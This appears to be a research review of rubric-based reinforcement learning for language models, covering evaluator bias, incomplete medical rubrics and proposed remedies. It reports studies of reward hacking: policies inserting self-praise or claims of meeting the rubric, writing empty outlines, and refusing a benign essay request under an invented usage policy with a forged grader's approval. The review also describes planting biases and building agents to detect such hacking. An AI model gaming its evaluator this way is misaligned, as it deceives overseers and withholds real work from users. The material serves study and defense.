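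In all four runs, the gap tracked the reference judges' score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Both peaked at step 250 in the weak medical run and at step 200 with the 14-billion policy. With the 32-billion policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the judges' score. The checkpoint at the gap's peak scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best checkpoint on the judges' score, while the checkpoint that the evaluator scored highest fell 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The gap's peak is therefore a good stopping point, though the differences in these runs were small.

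Longer answers don't seem to explain the result. Answers grew more in the weak runs than in the strong ones (4.1 times versus 2.8 times in medicine), yet the gap stopped closing in the weak runs.

Self-distillation tries to reduce a quantity closely related to this gap. If a developer trained the policy to close the gap directly, the gap would no longer be an independent check. It also misses anything the rubric omits, because the target answers follow the same criteria.

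### Correct marks on an incomplete rubric

To look for problems with the rubrics themselves, the researchers needed a case with as little evaluator error as possible, so they used the medical policy from the strong run. The three reference judges compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions, both with and without the rubrics. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

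The same judges produced both results, so a difference in judges' capability can't explain the reversal. On 432 questions, a majority of judges picked a clear winner both with and without the rubric. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of these, while the opposite happened on only 8.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average ratings before and after training, for the medical questions and for HealthBench:

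| Quality | Medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The decline was much milder on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the original on about 57% of the questions with a clear winner. The 78.4% figure therefore describes one set of questions and shouldn't be taken as typical.

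Overall ratings fell less when the evaluator was stronger. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak evaluator and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Evaluator error evidently caused much of the decline, but even the best of the four trained models, the one trained on science with the strong evaluator, won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

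The self-internalization gap did not reveal this. In both strong runs, the gap, the evaluator's score and the reference judges' rubric score all peaked near the end of training, so the runs would have looked successful to a developer tracking all three.

### What the points were for

The likeliest explanation is in the rubrics. A language model sorted the 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical questions, about 26 per question, by what each one asked the evaluator to check:

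| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Good style or communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
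| Correctness that the judge must verify | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The first five rows, which reward a response for including something, make up 90.2% of the weight. The last two make up 8.6%, and the rest fits no category. The policy gained most on safety disclaimers, which are among the easiest things to add because a sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

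Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubrics lean this way because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. A rubric's author can write down the right dose of bicarbonate, but not every false or irrelevant sentence that might follow it. The reward therefore favors adding material over leaving it out. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

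The number of false claims grew too. The researchers compared each question's answers at different checkpoints with that question's own average, because hard questions tend to have both lower scores and more errors, which would distort a comparison across questions. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). For the criteria about absence and correctness, the correlation with length was about zero.

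However, the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the presence criteria. The answers seem to have contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and an answer with 50 has five. The extra errors are still a problem for a patient who acts on one, but this is different from a policy whose individual claims become less accurate.

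None of this proves that the rubrics' imbalance caused the decline. Length, claims and rubric scores all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none affects the others. Testing for causation would mean changing the weights or adding criteria about faults, retraining and comparing the results, which the researchers leave to later work.

### Should rubric-free judging be the standard?

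The evidence for an incomplete rubric depends on the rubric-free judges being right about which answers are better, but their instructions favored accuracy over quantity. The judges had to rate five named qualities before giving an overall score, and to pay special attention to factual correctness. They also had to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one. On the correctness scale, one or two errors meant a 5 and five or more meant a 1. An answer that grew longer with the same error rate would therefore lose points for correctness.

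So "rubric-free" means only that the judges had no criteria for the particular question. They did have a short general rubric, which penalised several things the trained model did. Most readers would probably penalise them too, with good reason. But with a more neutral prompt, the original model might have won by less.

On the other hand, judges are usually biased towards long answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long medical answers kept high scores even when they were paired with unrelated questions. The paper's own study found that judges favour answers from their own model, with or without a rubric. Neither bias would help the original model here, since its answers were shorter and no judge had written either set of answers.

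Studies of rubric-free judging in general have had mixed results. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers after being told to make them excellent, good or intermediate. When the lawyers compared two answers directly, they picked the one of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they used expert-written rubrics, that answer scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Direct comparison took about two minutes, while rubric scoring took nearly five. Eight model judges also did better with direct comparison.

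About three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so the rubrics often did not distinguish between the answers. But the better answers were usually longer, and the lawyers may have relied on length. After reversing which answer was longer in 300 comparisons, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance.

*RubricBench* supports the opposite conclusion. Without a rubric, seven model judges matched human preferences on 39% to 57% of its answer pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With human-written rubrics, they matched 73% to 85%. The benchmark deliberately includes pairs where the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, so judges without a rubric would do better on ordinary answers than they did here. The two studies are compatible if a rubric beats an overall impression only when the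 rubric is good.

A judgment of a single quality can also be unreliable. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinicians on whether medical answers left out something important. When both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, and the judges often objected to gaps that clinicians considered unimportant. Those judges were weaker than the three in the Scale AI study, but even the gain in completeness may have come partly from material that doctors would consider unimportant.

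A policy can also learn to fool a reference judge that never supplies its reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained with the smaller judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it and declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores. The smaller judges had learned from its reasoning, so they probably shared its blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues chose reference judges with no such direct connection to the training evaluators, although GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as both evaluators.

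One standard that avoids rubric-free judging is a second rubric from a different source. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a single judge for both rubrics and found that training raised coverage of the training rubric by 5.5 points while the score on physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This suggests that a policy can satisfy one rubric and get worse by another reasonable standard.

Another is an exact calculation, where the task allows it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses a task with explicit rules, so a program can compute the true reward as well as a faulty verifier's reward. In two of its tests, a verifier that lacked one rule preferred the worse text 2.3% or 4.2% of the time, depending on the rule. A missing rule can therefore do little harm before training, but the policy may learn to produce the cases where it matters. No program exists that can compute the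 true reward for open-ended medical advice.

A blind comparison by clinicians would be the most convincing test. The Scale AI researchers had experts check the marks given on individual criteria, but not compare the trained model's answers with the original's. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison for a different system in *ResidencyRL*. They trained a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations, using a rubric that covered six areas of clinical practice and separate penalties for safety failures. Clinicians who didn't know which version they were judging preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases.

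Rubric training can therefore produce a large improvement by human standards. The penalties may have helped, but the model, task and rubric all differed from those in the Scale AI study. Liévin and colleagues also tested the complete method, so we can't tell from their result which part made the difference.

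## When the evaluator misapplies the rubric

An evaluator with a sound rubric can still reward the wrong things, because its marks depend partly on features that no criterion mentions, such as length, confidence or neat formatting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats the evaluator's score as a sum:

score = true quality + effect of the evaluator's biases + random error

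Training tends to reinforce answers that exploit the evaluator's biases. Suppose the policy writes sixteen answers to the bicarbonate question and one happens to end with "This covers every aspect of safe correction." If that sentence leads the evaluator to credit the answer with a warning it doesn't contain, the answer scores above the group's average, and the sentence becomes more probable along with the rest of the answer. More answers in later groups then contain it, so it is reinforced more often. Once nearly every answer ends this way, the undeserved points raise all the scores equally and cancel out of the advantages. The policy still keeps the habit, because an answer without the sentence now scores below average.

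Biases vary between evaluators and with their instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten reasoning models as judges. Switching models changed the judges' leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, although accuracy rarely changed much. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales but kept the description of each level. After the scores were converted back, every judge agreed less with its own original ratings than it did when simply repeating the task.

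### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality or all the evaluator's biases. CHERRL, the training environment introduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking*, gets around this by adding a known bias. One judge grades each answer against the rubric and a second checks only for a planted feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

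The planted features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, with one feature per run and eight runs in total. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where two measures had each reached a threshold: the gap between the reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

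Hacking took hold in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time. To explain the different starting points, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and computed

odds ratio = odds that a successful answer has the feature ÷ odds that an unsuccessful answer has it

If 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

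| Training prompts | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

For each set of prompts, features with higher ratios started spreading earlier. This is probably because training reinforces whatever good answers contain, so a feature common in them spreads before the bonus has much effect. But the early features all have ratios near 1, so the table mainly shows that features typical of bad answers take longer to spread.

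The researchers used a different measure for how easily a policy can exploit a bias once it has found it. They asked the untrained model to produce each feature on request. It succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with the words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. The format also spread far more slowly during training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. This pattern rests on a single feature, but it makes sense that a model is slow to exploit something it can't write reliably.

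A late start did not mean less damage. Training on HealthBench raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

Because the starting points are known, CHERRL can also test methods for detecting hacking. The researchers built an agent that reads training logs containing the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, measures how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began. The better of two versions found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the format run, where the shortcut spread so gradually that its starting step is debatable. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in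 three of the six runs.

All six of those runs contained hacking, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias. A real evaluator has many, and the agent might find them harder to separate.

### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, observed self-praise that they had not deliberately introduced. They gave a large model the rubric and told it to write example answers that would maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. They trained a smaller policy to imitate these answers from the questions alone, then trained it on science questions with rubric rewards from Qwen3-32B.

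After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for claiming to be correct or to comply with the rubric. One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The answer described itself as factual, clearly labelled and at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks for claiming to provide the derivation. A differently trained policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, received 0.648. The first policy's prompt never contained a rubric, so hiding the criteria did not prevent it from claiming to meet them.

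Wang and colleagues then had the same evaluator regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions not to give credit for such claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. Finally, a program removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

| Grading of the same 4,096 answers | Average score |
|---|---|
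| Original | 0.830 |
| New instructions | 0.422 |
| New instructions and checked quotations | 0.404 |

The program's check accounts for only about 4% of the drop. The warning and the requirement for quotations were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which of them caused most of the remaining drop. Either way, Qwen3-32B could recognise most of the empty claims once it had better instructions. Its original instructions were to mark each criterion true or false, with no explanation.

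A quotation proves only that the quoted text appears in the answer. An evaluator could accurately quote "This answer explains why the first correction is only partial" and still be wrong to give credit. Some criteria, such as those about length or omissions, have no passage to quote. Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading only to check finished answers. A policy trained against it might learn to write sentences that look good as quotations.

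To remove the apparent source of the claims, the researchers asked the large model for complete answers without telling it to maximise the score. The policy then developed another trick, writing outlines with instructions to "discuss" or "provide" the required content. One such outline about computer storage scored 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered this policy's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

A different preparation worked much better. The policy wrote its own answers instead of imitating finished ones, and the large model, which could see the rubric, corrected the policy's token probabilities. After the same reinforcement learning, the search flagged 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the average only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that imitation had taught the first policy to claim compliance, which the evaluator then rewarded. Their explanation fits the CHERRL results,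 since a policy can exploit a bias only after it has at least occasionally produced the feature that the bias favors.

Developers can also rewrite criteria that are easy to satisfy dishonestly. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, had one model read each criterion and write answers that should score at least 7 out of 10 while defeating the criterion's purpose. A second model, which did not know the scores, judged whether each answer defeated that purpose. Adding clauses to the criteria, such as statements of what not to reward and caps on the score, lowered the attacks' success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%. These rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the second model identified.

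Agreement between judges is a poor guide to which rubrics resist such attacks. Roy and colleagues compared six sources of rubrics, and the source with the lowest attack success rate, 29.7%, was also the one on which judges agreed least.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu and colleagues, whose policies learned to pass off refusals as good answers, tested this with judges that reason and judges that don't. They trained Qwen3 models to reproduce GPT-OSS-120B's scores, and trained some of them to imitate its reasoning as well. They then used each judge's scores as rewards to train a policy, and again checked the results with GPT-OSS-120B.

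Every policy trained with a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. Larger judges only delayed this, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it. Neither did giving the judge a rubric for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B. The table gives agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement | Policies trained with it |
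|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, no reasoning | 87.8 | GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell |
| 8 billion weights, reasons, but never imitated GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning | 86.0 | GPT-OSS-120B's scores fell |
| 8 billion weights, imitates GPT-OSS-120B's full reasoning | 89.3 | GPT-OSS-120B's scores kept rising |

The second and fourth judges agree with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well, but training with them produced opposite results. A fixed set of answers tests a judge on ordinary text, but during training the policy gradually moves toward text the judge scores incorrectly. High agreement before training is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will remain reliable during training.

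The rising scores in the last row were misleading too. Liu and colleagues found the fake refusals in the outputs of a Llama policy trained with a smaller reasoning judge of the same kind. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the policy declined, added a line marking the end of its response, and continued with what looked like a grader's note approving the refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy. The judge still gave high scores after they rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions to target the strategy.

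The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment that compares answers in the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on its hard prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This policy invented extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

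Reasoning made the judges harder to exploit, but the tricks that eventually worked also fooled stronger judges. A person reading a handful of these outputs would probably have noticed the problem at once, so reading samples is an easy safeguard even when every automatic score looks good.

### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* describes a remedy that changes the reward and keeps the same evaluator. The evaluator still marks every criterion, but at each training step a program leaves a new random selection of each rubric's criteria out of the reward. The same criteria count for all the answers in a group, so their scores remain comparable.

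When criteria are dropped at random, a trick that satisfies only one criterion earns points only some of the time. Suppose an answer is four points ahead of its group and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. If all four points come from one criterion, the lead becomes either four or zero, with a standard deviation of 2. If four criteria contribute one point each, the standard deviation is only 1. The average lead is two points either way. The less reliable signal should slow the learning of single-criterion tricks, though the researchers call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

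They compared dropout with the full-rubric runs described earlier, using the same Qwen3-8B policy and the same judges. The late scores and gaps are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
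| Late gap between evaluator and reference judge | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Dropout narrowed the gap by about two points in medicine and eight in science, but it only slowed the decline. In science, the policy trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5, ten points above the later average of the policy trained with dropout. Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout did, although a developer without a reference judge may not know when to stop.

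The benefit of dropping criteria also varied. For the smallest model, dropping half the medical criteria did not help and slightly widened the gap. For the 8B model, dropping 60% of them led to a worse score late in training than using the full rubric did. Each setting was run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy often remains when the other is dropped. At a 50% drop rate, both copies are dropped only a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which further improved the reference scores in both fields and at every model size. Grouping should still do little against an evaluator that accepts "this answer meets all requirements" as evidence for any criterion, because that claim raises the score whichever criteria remain.

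### Whether a critique gives the real reason for a score

When a policy is trained on critiques, the critique also needs to give the real reason for the score. If an evaluator marks an answer down for being short but the critique cites a missing warning, the policy will add the warning, which had nothing to do with the score.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this with pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by an older program. They showed judges the same pairs with no labels, correct labels, swapped labels or a meaningless badge. The texts never changed, but the judges' explanations shifted substantially to fit the labels. To counter this, the researchers had the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, and then score from those notes alone, which could not be changed. This made both the rankings and the explanations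 much more stable.

The order of critique and verdict also matters in training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had small judges mark rubric criteria with the critique first, the verdict first, or the verdict alone. Policies trained with the verdict-first judges had the best average score in 12 of 16 comparisons, usually by a small margin. In seven of eight settings, critiques also supported their verdicts more often when the verdict came first, as assessed by an auditing model.

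That second result is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model writes from left to right, so a critique that follows the verdict can't have influenced it. The critique fits the verdict because the judge wrote it to justify a decision it had already made. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak judges do worse with the critique first because a mistaken critique leads them to a mistaken verdict. Tapwal and colleagues also put the explanation first, but in their case it helped, possibly because their judges had to tie each note to a passage.

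### Separate criteria and overall impressions

An evaluator that gives one overall rating may not base it on the criteria at all. *Schematic adherence* measures how well a judge's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdicts. It is reported as R², the share of the variation in the verdicts that a formula based on the criterion scores can explain. The formula may include squares and interactions, so it allows for criteria that matter more in combination. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites values from an earlier study that range from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini.

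When R² is 0.10, the criterion scores explain only 10% of the variance in the overall rating, so a critique that went through the criteria one by one would be a poor guide to raising that rating. The unexplained part may be bias, random variation or a sensible reaction to something the rubric leaves out, and R² can't distinguish between them. Computing the reward from the criterion scores avoids the mismatch but gives up the evaluator's overall judgment, which produced better policies in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments.

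The opposite problem is a halo effect, where a general impression determines the mark on every criterion. Roy and colleagues estimated how many independent patterns a judge's criterion scores contained. Their estimates were 15 for twenty criteria from their own method and 10 for twenty from another method, although a complete halo effect would give only one. The scores did overlap, but some overlap is natural because an accurate answer is often complete too.

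Marking the whole rubric in one call can make the separate marks less informative. When Zhang and colleagues did this, a three-billion-parameter judge marked more criteria as met, especially those early and in the middle of the list. For one policy, the share of science questions on which all eight answers earned the same reward rose from 4.7% to 25.3%. A larger judge was much less affected. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that marking criteria together takes less effort but is somewhat less accurate. A majority vote over several judgments helped, with diminishing returns, but voting can't remove a bias shared by every judgment.

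More accurate marks do not always train better policies. With their larger judge, Zhang and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 10 on each criterion were less accurate than yes-or-no marks in all four settings. Yet the 0-to-10 scores produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because they created fewer ties.

Critiques can also be useful without being faithful. In another test, a judge read the rubric and an answer and chose up to three general improvements from a fixed list of eight. It then turned them into specific advice in a separate call without the rubric. This limited how much of the rubric could leak. Revising the answer once with this advice raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The policies' weights did not change, so the test doesn't show whether training on such advice would improve their first answers.

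## When the rubric omits or misweighs what is wanted

Careful marking can't make up for a faulty rubric. In the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and even the policy trained with a strong evaluator learned to write longer answers with more false claims. Several groups have tried to repair rubrics or the formulas that turn marks into rewards. Most repairs helped, but the gain was usually smaller than the loss the fault had caused.

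### Earning back the points for a missed decision

A weighted sum lets an answer miss its most important criterion and make up the points elsewhere, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. One policy trained on such a sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The answer failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

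The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, keeps what the criteria ask for and changes how they combine. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. For an urgent medical question, these might cover ruling out dangers, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

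reward = weight of fully satisfied groups ÷ total weight

The model also rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care.

The bicarbonate rubric shows why grouping may not be enough. Suppose one group covers the calculation and the severity of the acidosis, for 13 points, and another covers the safe dose, for 10. The answer that calculates 780 mEq correctly and prescribes all of it still earns 13/23, while the safe answer with no calculation earns 10/23. The dangerous answer stays ahead because points add up across groups. It would score zero only if the calculation group had a failure clause against giving the full amount at once.

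Grouping reduces the reward for meeting an easy criterion on its own. Under the weighted sum, an answer always earns 2 points for saying that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis. When that criterion is grouped with three others, the answer earns 13 points for meeting all four and nothing otherwise.

The researchers checked these incentives before training anything. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how many points each reward gained or lost:

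| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rephrasing an answer moved each reward by about one point, so the smallest changes mean little. The weighted sum increased the reward substantially for name-dropping and reduced it almost not at all for leaving out the key advice. ProRubric penalized the needless test heavily, but the key advice still added only about two points.

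#### How much the new formula recovered

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with different rewards. On HealthBench, they separately measured how well answers met the general criteria that physicians had agreed on and the detailed criteria for each conversation.

| Reward | Physicians' general criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
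| Weighted sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Revising the weights achieved nothing, even though the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped. Changing how the marks were combined recovered 9 to 11 of the 28 lost points, which supports the claim that adding up separate criteria was part of the problem. In medicine, though, a developer could get the same benefit by asking the evaluator for one overall rating. The rewritten groups were more useful in science, where they recovered 7.5 points, while the simpler alternatives recovered at most 3.2.

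Stopping early would not have fixed the weighted sum. In a repeat of the medical runs, the model trained on it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 on the physicians' criteria within 50 steps. The model trained with ProRubric still scored 50.3 at that point, but it ended at 35.3. Its answers also grew to more than three times the length of the untrained model's, because adding material still raised the reward whenever it completed another group.

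One comparison casts doubt on reinforcement learning itself. The researchers also trained the model to imitate answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. That model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, well above the untrained model, and did about as well as ProRubric on the detailed criteria. It lost about five points on GPQA-Diamond, the test of difficult science questions. The rubrics were evidently good enough for choosing between finished answers, even though they did damage when reinforcement learning let a policy search for ways to raise its score.

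All these scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also wrote ProRubric's groups. Using another model to write the groups changed the result by less than two points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65). When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical policy to the untrained model in about two thirds of the decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. So it isn't clear that training with the repaired reward improved the model's medical answers.

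### Qualities that decline as the total rises

Gains in one broad quality can also compensate for weakness in another. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During training, the total score kept rising while the style score levelled off.

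The dimensions overlap, so the researchers used a statistical method to isolate what was unique to each. The parts unique to style and to factual reliability both fell. Criteria about conciseness made up a third of the style weight, and the policy met them less and less often as it learned to list redundant or irrelevant material that satisfied other criteria.

Dimensions with many heavily weighted criteria dominate the total. To counter this, Xia and colleagues have answers compete within each dimension:

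1. Score every answer separately on each dimension that the rubric covers.
2. Within each dimension, subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Average the results, giving every dimension equal weight.
4. Standardise those averages across the group to get the advantages.

Suppose a rubric has 9 points for content and 1 for being concise:

| Answer | Content points | Concise? | Advantage, weighted sum | Advantage, dimensions balanced |
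|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | No | +1.34 | +0.58 |
| B | 6 | Yes | +0.45 | +0.92 |
| C | 5 | No | −1.34 | −1.67 |
| D | 5 | Yes | −0.45 | +0.17 |

B now gets more reinforcement than A, which rewards the policy for staying concise. But training also reinforces D, whose content ties for the worst in the group. The method discards the weights between dimensions, which is a mistake if the rubric's author had a good reason for them, such as making a safe dose count more than neat formatting.

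In practice, the method did well. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 600 steps and compared it with the weighted sum and with rubric dropout, which leaves out criteria at random. These are average scores over steps 400 to 600, when rubric training often goes wrong:

| Test | Untrained | Weighted sum | Better dropout rate | Dimensions balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
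| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

The medical rubrics were already the most evenly weighted, which may be why balancing did no better than dropout there. The nine-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is somewhat uncertain because that test has only 198 questions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the difference between ProRubric and the weighted sum on the same test ranged from −5.6 to +6.6 points across three repeated runs. The chat and ResearchQA gains are smaller but were measured on more questions.

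Standardising the dimensions before averaging them matters a lot. When the researchers skipped this step, the chat score fell to 64.8, below the weighted sum's score, because dimensions with widely spread scores dominated the average. Balancing also didn't stop answers from getting longer. They grew by nearly 40% between steps 400 and 600 in both runs, though at step 600 the balanced run's answers were about 13% shorter than the weighted sum's.

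#### Filling gaps with people's preferences

Balancing can't restore a quality that the rubric never mentions, and a single prompt's rubric covered only two to five dimensions. Xia and colleagues therefore added a reward model that had learned from choices between whole answers. Such a model may respond to qualities that nobody wrote down, but it also responds to many that the rubric already covers. To avoid rewarding those twice, they kept only the part of its score that the rubric couldn't predict. With one rubric dimension, and both scores standardised, this is

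new information = (preference score − ρ × rubric score) ÷ √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two. If ρ is 0.6, an answer one standard deviation above average on both gets 0.5. An answer that the preference model likes equally well, but that is one standard deviation below average on the rubric, gets 2.

Combining the rubric and preference-model rewards with their overlap removed raised the late chat score to 79.6. Simply adding the two rewards gave 78.1, and the preference model alone gave 77.1, almost ten points more than the rubric alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a preference model, and removing the overlap added about a point and a half. Arena-Hard may favour this approach because its judge also compares whole answers. Xia and colleagues tested it only on chat because they had no suitable preference models for science or medicine, the fields where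 developers rely on rubrics most.

### Updating the rubric as the model changes

A rubric written before training can't cover every habit that a policy will develop, just as people often discover their criteria only while grading. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives an example in which a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. The rubric gives full marks both to an answer that adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and to one that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility.

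The method looks for such differences during training. At each step, the current policy and a comparison model answer the same question. The comparison model can be the original model or the policy from the previous step. Another language model, o3-mini, examines eight pairs of answers, lists differences that the rubric misses and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the original ones before the evaluator grades the answers.

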